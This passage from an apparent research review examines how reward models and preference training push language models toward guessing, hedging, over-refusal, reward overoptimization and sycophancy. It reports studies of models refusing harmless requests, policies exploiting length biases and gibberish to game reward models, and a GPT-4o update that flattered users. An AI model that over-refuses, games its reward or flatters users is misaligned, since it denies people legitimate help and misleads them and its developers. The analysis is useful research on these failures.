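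The MMLU test compared two models. In the first model's training data, the target letters were spread evenly across A to D. The second model's data kept that spread for familiar questions, but the target was B for half of the unfamiliar questions and C for the other half. On those unfamiliar questions, guessing evenly among four letters gives an average loss of 1.39, while splitting the probability between B and C lowers it to 0.69. Both models favored the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter and the second model's approached 50% for B and 50% for C, whatever the correct letter was.

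On TriviaQA, a model trained on the true answer to every question gave wrong answers more often as the questions became less familiar. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that reply more often instead. A third model, trained on just as many "I don't know" labels but with the labels unrelated to familiarity, gave the reply about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. The number of "I don't know" labels therefore mattered less than whether the model could detect which questions had them.

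All of these models had 7 billion parameters. The experiments show what a model does with labels it cannot work out, but not how many more labels a smaller model would be unable to work out.

### When abstaining beats guessing

A model trained to imitate labels it cannot work out does best by matching how often each label appears in the training data. In reinforcement learning, it does best by choosing the response with the highest average reward, which usually means giving the same response every time.

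Kang and colleagues gave a reward of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. If p is the model's chance of being right, answering earns on average

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

In one version of the experiment, abstaining scored 0, so answering was better only when the chance of being right was above 60%. A random guess among four letters is right a quarter of the time and loses 1.75 points on average. In the other version, abstaining lost 3 points, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing was better whenever there was any chance of being right. As expected, on unfamiliar questions the model with no penalty for abstaining abstained more and more often, while the other increasingly guessed.

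*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives the general rule. If a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −λ, the model should abstain whenever its confidence is below λ/(1 + λ). Kang's first version corresponds to a λ of 1.5. *Honesty over Accuracy* suggests a λ of 1 for homework help, which puts the threshold at 50%, and 100 for medical diagnosis, which puts it at 99%. With a λ of 100, declining almost every hard question is the correct response to the reward.

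### Reward models that cannot check an answer

Kang and colleagues also trained reward models to score answers as true (1) or false (0). Half of the familiar training examples were true and half were false. The models' scores for anything unfamiliar drifted toward 1 when the unfamiliar training examples were all true, and toward 0 when they were all false.

This matters because a reward model's training answers often come from a stronger model. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's answers to requests for biographies and for plots of books and films. Some high-scoring answers contained facts unfamiliar to Llama 2 7B, and the reward model then badly overrated unfamiliar answers. They trained a second reward model on Llama 2 7B's own answers. Its answers to unfamiliar requests were mostly wrong and had low scores, so the second reward model learned to give unfamiliar material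 low scores.

They then used each reward model in reinforcement learning and measured the share of true facts in the resulting texts.

| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement, reward model trained on Llama 2 7B's own answers | 64% | 80% |

The improvement came partly from vaguer answers. When asked about the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the imitation model invented a small yellow dog and its owner. The model trained with the cautious reward model wrote only that the show was a series of short films featuring puppets.

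In some of the preference pairs used for Olmo 3, a strong model wrote the chosen answer and a weak model wrote the rejected one. Such pairs could have the same effect as the GPT-3.5 data. Considerations that a small reward model cannot assess would appear mostly in the chosen answers, so it might learn to reward anything it cannot assess. Kang and colleagues did not test such pairs.

Models that detect false statements offer a recent parallel. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) reports that such detectors tend to reproduce the rate of errors in their training data, whatever the rate in the test data. In one training set, 96% of the examples contained a false statement, and the detector trained on it flagged too many errors in texts that had few. But the benchmark does not separate familiar from unfamiliar texts, so these detectors may simply have learned one overall rate.

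### How hedging could become the default

In the first section's example, a model cannot tell ten medical questions apart, and seven of them call for a warning to see a doctor. If the model is trained to imitate the best answer to each, it has to guess, and it includes the warning at random 70% of the time.

Preference training can make warnings much more frequent, because DPO can magnify a modest preference, as the previous section showed. Suppose each pair contains one answer with a warning and one without, and the judge prefers the warning in 70% of pairs. With β at 0.1, the ideal DPO solution multiplies the odds of a warning by (0.7 / 0.3)^10, or about 4,800, so the model practically always warns.

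Training on numerical scores can make a model cautious by default even when caution is usually the worse choice. Suppose only three of the ten questions need the warning, and the model loses one point for an unnecessary warning and five for a missing one. It would lose seven points by always warning and fifteen by never warning, so it does best by always warning. Preference pairs on the same ten questions would make the plain answer the default, because they do not record that a missing warning is five times as bad as an unnecessary one.

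Kang's experiments support the general rule behind these examples, but applying it to value judgments is an inference. That inference assumes the judge rewarded caution in the cases the student cannot distinguish. If the judge had rewarded decisiveness in those cases, the same rule would predict a confident guess.

A student also might not recognize these cases as a group. A model may be able to treat an obscure name as a sign that it lacks the relevant knowledge. But the question about the father who can no longer live alone uses ordinary words about an ordinary family, and a small model could find nothing unfamiliar in it while missing the father's ignored interest. Kang's third TriviaQA model would then be the better comparison, and the student would also hedge on questions it could have answered well.

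Some developers already guard against systematic hedging as a way to win reward. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains a model to describe images, sets a limit on ambiguous phrases based on the length of each description. Each phrase over the limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra phrases cut it by 39%. This precaution doesn't show how often the model would have hedged without it.

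### Refusals that depend on wording

Over-refusal means turning down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. XSTest, an early test for it, contains safe and unsafe prompts with similar structures. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) quotes one of the safe ones, "How do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program. A model that refuses to answer has probably reacted to the word "kill".

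The evidence does not show a simple trend of smaller models refusing harmless prompts more often, although limited capacity would be a natural reason for them to do so. A model that cannot tell harmful prompts from harmless ones needs one response for both, and refusal is the best choice if the developer punishes harmful answers severely.

*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* found that Llama 3 8B refused 4.22% of XSTest's safe prompts, while Qwen 2.5 7B refused only 0.44%. The two models are almost the same size, so something other than size must explain most of this nearly tenfold difference. Refusal rates also depend on the test. OR-Bench uses more ambiguous prompts than XSTest, and a model that seems to refuse appropriately on one may refuse far too much on the other.

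*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found no effect of parameter count on refusals of politically sensitive prompts. The model most inclined to refuse outright had 8 billion parameters, and the one most inclined to comply had 7 billion. The paper attributes such differences in behavior to developers' safety training.

In one family of code-writing models, refusals generally rose with size. *Willing but Unable* (2026) tested the family on two sets of prompts about known types of security flaw. On one set, the 3-billion-parameter model refused nothing, the 7-billion model refused about 73% of prompts and the 14-billion model refused all of them. On the other set, the rates were 7%, 5% and 100%. The instructions were identical in both sets and only the surrounding context differed, so the 7-billion model's refusals depended on more than the request. The smaller models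 may have refused less because they had less safety training. *Willing but Unable* describes this explanation as plausible but cannot confirm it from one family. Many of the refusals may also have been appropriate, so these results are weaker evidence about over-refusal than XSTest's.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) offers a better comparison because it uses the same safety training at every model size. It separates two parts of a typical refusal, the statement that the model will not help and the reason for it. Training on the statement increased false refusals, while training on the reason alone produced the fewest false refusals and kept the models about as safe. This held for both small models (2 and 3 billion parameters) and large ones (70 and 72 billion). Shortening the reason to one sentence made little difference, so the advantage did not come from longer answers.

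One possible explanation is that a refusal statement such as "I can't help with that" fits any harmful prompt equally well, so a model can learn it as a default answer without learning what makes a prompt harmful. A reason for refusing usually has to mention the particular harm, and a harmless prompt contains no such harm. If this is right, the form of the training answers causes much of the over-refusal, in large models as well as small ones.

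Reward models can also learn to favor refusals, because refusals often have good labels. Ravuru and Srivastava found that in the safety part of RewardBench 2, answers containing a refusal phrase were always labeled as preferred when the prompt concerned personal information. Answers with apologetic words such as "sorry" were preferred 89% of the time, and those that opened with an apology or a refusal 78% of the time.

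A reward model could therefore do well on much of this test by detecting apologies. Refusing is often the right response to a request for someone's private details, so the cue is not entirely spurious. But a good score doesn't show whether the model recognizes harm or just the word "sorry". Safety classifiers learn a shortcut like this from confounded data, and Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that smaller versions generally relied on it more, by six to seven points on average.

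### Training that favors confidence

Hedging does not seem to be the general default when a model cannot work something out. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that, on factual questions, models hedged in only 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones, so hedging carried some information about errors, but not much.

Some questions in the same study left out what they referred to. Models' answers to these questions were wrong 52% of the time, and the models hedged these wrong answers about as often as wrong answers to complete questions. Only 27 of 471 answers stated an assumption or pointed out the missing information. Most of these models therefore guessed confidently when information was missing, as Kang's account predicts for a model trained mainly on direct answers.

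Reward models may encourage this. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that when Leng and colleagues added numerical confidence ratings to otherwise identical answers, reward models gave higher scores to the more confident versions. The paper attributes this preference to the people who label the data, who tend to mark down expressions of uncertainty and to miss more factual errors in assertive answers. If so, a larger reward model trained on the same labels could have the same bias.

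In the hedging test by Fein and colleagues, putting "I'm not entirely sure" in front of the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points across the five reward models. Accuracy fell least, by 9.4 points, in the old DeBERTa model. This smaller drop doesn't indicate better judgment, because DeBERTa's accuracy was already close to 50% without the hedge and had little room to fall.

A fairer test compares a hedged and a direct version of the same wrong answer. The hedged version is better because it is less misleading. Averaged over four sets of questions, the 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork model preferred the hedged version only 5% of the time, and the 8-billion-parameter model 13% of the time. Fein and colleagues also appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and checked whether the reward models preferred higher confidence on the questions they judged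 correctly. The correlation was 0.07 for the smaller Skywork model, 0.18 for the larger one, and 0.35 for a third that also had 8 billion parameters but was built on Llama. More capacity may help a reward model match confidence to correctness, but the choice of base model made at least as much difference.

Whether hedging is rewarded or punished can also change quickly. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) is mainly about how reward models come to prefer harmful advice. In one control experiment, Puri and Prakash trained the Llama-based Skywork model on 1,000 pairs of medical answers. Both answers in each pair were sound, and the politer one was labeled "chosen". The politer answers also contained 37% more hedge words.

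Before this training, the difference in hedge words between two answers had a correlation of only 0.07 with the difference in their scores. Afterwards the correlation was 0.26. Training on a thousand pairs was enough to create a modest preference for hedging that nobody had asked for, with no change in the model's size. The politer answers were also 29% longer and often contained exclamation marks, so the correlation may partly reflect other features of a polite style.

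The new preference for hedge words may have led the model to favor some harmful advice. Puri and Prakash tested it on 799 pairs of sound and harmful advice, in which the harmful answers hedged more. The original model never preferred the harmful answer, while the politeness-trained one preferred it in 9.5% of pairs. They suggest the hedging as a possible cause, along with the more reassuring tone that the harmful answers shared with the polite ones. The sound answers' average lead had also shrunk from 37 points to 3, so even a weak preference for hedge words could reverse some verdicts.

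The Llama-based Skywork model lost 27 points of accuracy in Fein's test, but hedge words hardly changed its scores in Puri and Prakash's. Harmful content probably dominated the scores in the second test and hid smaller effects. The two tests also measure different kinds of hedging. Someone who says "I'm not entirely sure" admits ignorance, while words such as "usually" and "might" only soften a recommendation. A reward model could penalize the first kind and not the second, and the ones Bharadwaj and colleagues tested even scored vague answers higher. A small model trained against such a reward model would learn to give vague answers in a confident tone.

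## What optimization does to a reward model's shortcuts

In most of the tests described so far, reward models judged existing answers. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes the answers and is trained to raise their scores, so a bias too small to affect the reward model's ordinary judgments can come to dominate the policy's answers.

Suppose a reward model for the siblings example gives an answer two points for considering the father's wishes and a tenth of a point for each sentence. If the answers in each preference pair never differ by more than ten sentences, length changes the gap between their scores by at most one point. The reward model then correctly orders every pair in which only one answer considers the father's wishes, so testing it on such pairs would reveal no errors. But once a policy has earned the two points, it can raise its score further only by adding sentences,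 and it can always add more. An answer that ignores the father's wishes scores higher than one that considers them if it is 21 sentences longer.

### A large judge and its small students

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a policy can raise a reward model's score before real quality falls. Paying people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the OpenAI researchers used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the judge. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained student reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each student and tracked the gold model's score. These GPT-3 models are old, but the experiment is a small-scale example of a small model learning a larger one's judgments.

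They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n answers and the student reward model picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Either way, the gold score rose and later fell while the student's own score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one, the gold score followed

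best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are fitted numbers. (This β is not the price of drifting from earlier sections.) The researchers chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. For reinforcement learning, it is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd. The values of α and β in this table are only illustrative.

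| Method | α | β | d at peak | KL at peak | Gold score at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 4.0 (n ≈ 150) | 1.00 |
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 6.3 (n ≈ 1,400) | 1.25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.50 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.40 | 4.5 | 20.1 | 1.79 |

In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for student reward models of every size, while β fell smoothly as they grew. The formula therefore gives them all nearly the same gold score at d = 1. A small reward model was about as useful as a large one over a short distance, but optimization against it had to stop sooner. With best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with size, and β again fell as the models grew.

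Random errors alone would not make the gold score fall. If a student's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread, optimizing the student's score raises the gold score by half as much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data, where a rule such as "longer is better" stops being true. They interpret the lower β of larger reward models as greater robustness to such answers.

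One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter reward model picked "A sponge" from ten candidate answers, a sentence about a tornado from 100 candidates, and a strange definition of a pothole from 30,000. The gold model scored the pothole definition slightly higher than the sponge, so it evidently had weaknesses of its own. The experiment cannot measure how far the gold model's scores depart from human judgment.

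The amount of data mattered as well as model size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, student reward models of every size did little better than chance, and the larger ones did not get past this threshold with much less data. Four passes over the same 2,000 pairs did not raise the gold score, while one pass over 8,000 different pairs raised it substantially. An undertrained reward model may therefore need new pairs, not just more training steps. Weak evidence also suggests that reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size. If so, more data could make up for some of a small model's disadvantage.

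In their setup, a KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given distance from the original policy. It only made training settle earlier. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. Collecting new labels on the policy's latest answers and retraining the reward model looks more promising. If the coefficients stay the same, doing this in k rounds would add β · d · log k to the gold score. In the table's third row, four rounds would add 1.88 points to a peak of 1.36. They derived this gain from their formula but did not test it, and it cannot hold when k is large.

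### How far a given number of comparisons can take a policy

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with current models. Their judge was a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia, and their students were Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n selection reached with each student.

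They also proved a limit for a simplified setting in which the values of answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no method can improve the average answer by more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, allowing the policy to drift further cannot raise this limit and risks overoptimization. More comparisons raise it very slowly. If the limit grows with the square root of log M, using 500 times as many comparisons, as in the experiment, raises it by about 40%.

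The measured peaks followed that square-root-of-log curve closely for all three student sizes, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the 0.6-billion model. The trend also held when noise changed the judge's labels in a third of the pairs. The formula has no term for the size of the reward model, because it gives an upper limit that applies even to a learner that uses the comparisons perfectly. A small reward model can fall short of this limit, but a larger one trained on the same pairs cannot exceed it.

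### How much of the improvement was length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) reports that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement that preference training with reinforcement learning had brought over the starting model. A policy can therefore look much better after training on a reward that contains no value judgment. Some of the improvement may still be real, since longer answers can be more informative, but a judge who likes length will see improvement either way.

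DPO has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score and found that the reinforcement learning curve also fitted DPO and related methods. Smaller models relied more on length, and so did models that were kept close to their starting point during training. This supports the idea that limited capacity pushes a model toward simple features. But keeping a model close to its starting point doesn't change its number of parameters, so the cause may be how much training can change a model rather than its size.

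Adding a length correction to the objective changed the relation between KL divergence and win rate but did not reduce overoptimization, and may have made it worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* surveyed 30 published attempts to correct biases in preference training, most of them aimed at length. In five of them, including *A Long Way to Go*, real quality fell in at least one setting, though two of the five drops appeared only in the survey's own retests.

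### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

*Reward Bias Substitution* explains that a correction can work as intended and still do harm because features of answers tend to occur together. For instance, hedging takes extra words, so a policy that must write shorter answers may drop its hedges and sound more confident.

The paper works this out for features that follow bell curves and a reward that is a weighted sum of them. Let a be the reward model's weight on length and β once again the price of drifting. In the original policy's answers, let ρ be the correlation between length and confidence, and s the correlation between length and quality. Removing length from the reward then changes the optimized policy's averages by

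confidence: −ρ · a/β

quality: −s · a/β

measured in standard deviations. Suppose a is 0.5 and β is 0.25, and longer answers tend to be slightly less confident (ρ = −0.3) and slightly better (s = 0.2). Removing the length term shortens the average answer by two standard deviations, as the developer wanted. It also raises confidence by 0.6 and lowers quality by 0.4. The reward model's weight on confidence does not appear in the formula, so confidence would rise even if the reward model were indifferent to it.

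The paper classifies corrections by what happens to real quality and to the other irrelevant features.

| Real quality | Other irrelevant features unchanged | Another irrelevant feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

This classification is broad. If shortening the answers also made them less flattering, the correction would go in the right-hand column, although most developers would welcome it.

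The main theorem shows that tests that score a fixed set of answers, as most reward model benchmarks do, cannot determine how a correction will turn out after optimization. The proof uses four cases with the same reward model, correction and test answers, in which only the policy at the start of training differs. Every possible test on those answers gives the same result in all four cases, even if the tester knows each answer's true quality. Yet after optimization, one case is a success, one a contaminated success, one a substitution and one an overcorrection. A second theorem shows that the developer can distinguish the cases by optimizing a policy with and without the correction, then comparing the two policies' answers on real quality and on every irrelevant feature of concern. This requires a list of those features, and optimization pressure can still shift to a feature missing from the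 list.

In the paper's main experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B against the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model built on Llama, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. They repeated each setting four times. As the penalty increased, several measures changed:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
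| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice MMLU questions did not change. Training without the length penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. It is less certain that optimization pressure shifted from length to confidence. Stated confidence rose by only four points, and a small model under a length penalty could also lose accuracy because it writes less before answering. The experiment tested only one policy size, so it does not show whether a larger model would have been affected less.

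Penalizing length also did not change every feature correlated with it. The team collected 14,375 answers from eight models to people who described a personal conflict in which Reddit users had judged them at fault. Answers that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could have encouraged agreement. In the training experiment, the penalty had no significant effect on how often the policy gave in to the user.

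The team also tested two published corrections on five reward models by having each model pick the best of several answers. One correction fits a smooth curve to scores as a function of length and subtracts it. On a set of general prompts, this cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But that correlation was calculated across answers to different prompts, while a policy's answer is compared only with other answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models preferred shorter ones after the correction, and for three of them this preference was stronger than their original preference for longer or shorter answers. On school mathematics problems, all five favored longer answers after the correction, and one model's choices became 3.6 points less accurate.

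The other correction, by Fein and colleagues, removes a direction from the reward model's internal states. It still improved the chosen answers for four of the five reward models, so correcting a single bias can work. But none of the 30 published attempts in the survey included enough information to rule out substitution.

### A length penalty on a 4-billion-parameter model

A length penalty can change a small model's habits even without a learned reward model. In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with the reward

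accuracy · (1 − 0.4 · sigmoid(z))

where accuracy is 1 or 0 and z is the number of standard deviations by which an answer exceeds the average length of the correct answers to the same problem. A correct answer of average length earns 0.8, a very short one nearly 1, and a wrong one nothing.

The model then took more shortcuts on tasks it had not trained on. When asked to count the spelling mistakes in a long text that contained one, the original model checked word by word and was right 94% of the time, while the trained model was right 84%. In half of its errors, the trained model had skimmed the text paragraph by paragraph and found no mistake. When told to go step by step, it went back to checking each word, so it had not lost the ability.

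In a programming task, a model trained under a stronger penalty often left out parts of the code that it only needed to copy. When the researchers rearranged the code so that a later part needed a change, the model included that part and its success rate recovered. It had learned to leave out the text that mattered least, although the result still did not follow the instructions.

On 2,500 requests involving fraud and deception, the penalty made curt refusals more common and explained refusals less common in Qwen3-4B and two other small models. The overall refusal rate hardly changed. Pressure to be brief may strengthen a model's tendency to refuse curtly by default.

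At least one side effect was good. When a hint in the question had swayed the model's answer, its written reasoning mentioned this more often after training with the penalty. On 100 everyday requests, another model detected no clear change in made-up facts, confusion, tone or the amount of information. The penalty here applied only to correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, which may explain why it did less harm than the one in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

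### Do more capable policies exploit a reward model more?

A small reward model is easier to exploit, but a small policy might also be worse at exploiting it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by training agents of different sizes in simulated environments with deliberately flawed rewards. Larger agents earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In some environments the change was sudden, because agents switched to a different strategy at a certain size. Longer training had a similar effect, with both rewards rising at first and the true one then falling.

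Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not find this in language models when they compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from optimization because it started from a higher gold score, but both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between the student reward model's score and the gold score was also nearly the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Unlike the simulated agents, the language models also started with fluent answers, and optimization moved them only a limited distance from those answers in this experiment. Extra capacity may therefore have given them few new ways to exploit the reward.

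Together with the DPO results, this suggests that policy size affects which flaws a policy exploits. A small policy can easily write longer answers, and it seems to rely on length more than a large one does. It cannot carry out the elaborate strategies that other flaws reward. Nobody has tested this by training small and large language models against one reward model that contains both kinds of flaw.

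### Whether a more accurate reward model is a better teacher

In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment, larger reward models generally led to better policies, but all the reward models had the same architecture and learned from the same judge. Outside such controlled comparisons, a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to policy quality. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found that increasing a reward model's capacity did not necessarily produce a better policy, even after careful tuning at each size. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out data produced worse policies than others with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from less data.

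*Reward Bias Substitution* cites similar results for language models. In a 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues, the reward model with the highest score on the RewardBench test produced the weakest policy. Malik and colleagues later found that a high benchmark score may not carry over when the reward model and the policy come from different model families. Zhang, Huo and colleagues trained a model to produce nonsense that the top reward model on RewardBench 2 scored above answers by GPT-5 (*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, 2026).

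This is partly because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while training also depends on their size. Doubling every score leaves accuracy unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, so the policy moves further. A reward model that is safe for one policy at one setting may therefore cause overoptimization at another. For a developer with a small student, a more useful test than accuracy is to optimize that student a short distance against each candidate reward model and have an independent judge read the answers.

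## Sycophancy, traced through training stages and released models

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. A small model could become sycophantic simply because it cannot tell when the user is wrong. Suppose four out of five user claims are true, and the judge always prefers the accurate answer. A model that can detect whether an answer agrees with the user, but not whether the claim is true, will learn to use agreement as a proxy for accuracy, just as the student that detected only length learned to favor longer answers. It will then also prefer answers that agree with false claims, although the judge never rewarded them.

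If this were the whole explanation, larger models would be less sycophantic, and a model that could answer a question correctly on its own would correct a user who got it wrong. The evidence on both points is mixed.

### What preferences and reward signals favor

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people reward it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to compare the answers in 15,000 preference pairs on 23 features, then predicted from those features which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also improved its chances.

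"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested 266 common misconceptions. On the hardest ones, the reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred a persuasive answer that agreed with the user over a well-explained correction 45% of the time. People also became less reliable on harder misconceptions, which suggests that judges favor agreement more when they cannot check the facts. However, using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began.

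*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human preference data, taking into account that agreeing with the user is often correct. The chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one more often than the reverse, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The margin was often largest where the user's claim was valid. On false claims about moral or interpersonal matters, it ranged from +23.4 points in votes from Chatbot Arena to −2.3 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries, so some human data reward flattery and some penalize it. Data that reward agreement with valid claims could still teach a weak model to agree with everything, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these datasets to test this.

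A reward signal can make a large model sycophantic as well. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the large model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

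Changing only the relative weights of rewards can reverse what a model learns. Suppose the main signal subtracts two points for endorsing a reckless plan and user ratings add three. If the ratings have 30% of the weight and the main signal has the rest, endorsing the plan lowers the total reward by half a point. At 50%, it raises the reward by half a point.

A lack of capacity is a poor explanation for the flattery, because the earlier version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored gave more balanced answers. It is less clear how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and described its assessment as early. Its pre-release tests did not measure sycophancy, and the users who tried the update liked it, though some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off.

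AI judges can favor agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage it, such as supportiveness and social harmony. They had Claude Opus write scoring rubrics for each value without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views". The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning, using either a rubric that emphasized a value or one that emphasized its opposite.

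The first kind of rubric produced more inappropriate agreement for all 20 values, but the average difference was small (39.9% against 36.9%). A neutral rubric gave 37.9%. When the researchers picked values at random instead, the differences went in both directions. Most of this small model's inappropriate agreement therefore did not depend on which rubric it trained on.

### Sycophancy at each training stage

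Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for the training stage at which sycophancy appears. They tested SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion), three open models whose developers had released checkpoints, or copies of a model saved at different points in training. All three had gone through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers) and preference training.

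The researchers used three tests. In SycEval, the model answers questions about mathematics and medicine, then receives an objection that proposes a different answer. The test measures how often the model changes a correct answer to a wrong one. In a 2022 test by Perez and colleagues, the model reads a description of a user's background and opinions, then chooses between two positions, so a score of 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT scores advice on whether it validates the user emotionally, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's assumptions.

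| Test | Model | Pretrained | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
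| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. After fine-tuning, every model already scored at least 92% of what it would score after preference training. The largest later increase, on the Perez test for OLMo 3, came from a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

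The change is clearest in SmolLM3's answers to open-ended requests for advice, which validated the user 37% of the time after pretraining, 81% after fine-tuning and 76% after preference training, compared with 19% for human answers. The number of parameters stayed the same, so size alone does not determine how often a model validates users. But the audit cannot show whether a larger model would have learned less of this behavior from the same examples. ELEPHANT also has no correct answers to compare with, so some of the validation may have been appropriate.

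The 37% for pretrained SmolLM3 covers only its coherent answers, about a third of the total. Counting all its answers gives 22%. On SycEval, the prompt for pretrained models ended with "Revised Answer:", which invites a changed answer, so some of the apparent improvement after fine-tuning may come from the switch to a normal chat format.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They extracted a direction for it from each final model's internal states, much as Fein and colleagues had done for hedging. Adding this direction to those states made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 clearly more sycophantic but had little effect on OLMo 3. They then measured how strongly each training dataset activated the direction. Fine-tuning and preference data had similar averages, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. The four highest-scoring datasets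 were all used for fine-tuning.

This is weaker evidence than the test scores. The highest-scoring examples often contained words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly reflect a cheerful tone. Averages are also a poor measure of what a model learns from DPO, because DPO trains on the differences between the two answers in a pair. In all three model families, the chosen answers activated the direction more than the rejected ones.

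Human preferences may also have reached the small models indirectly, because larger models that had been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data. The audit therefore identifies the stage at which the small models became sycophantic, but not the original source of the behavior.

### Judging both sides of a dispute

Another part of the audit asked the models for moral verdicts. Yang and colleagues took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The forum had sided with the writer every time. Each post had a second version, told from the other person's point of view. The models read each version separately and answered only whether its narrator was at fault. A model that cleared both people had sided with whoever was telling the story. The researchers also used 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had blamed.

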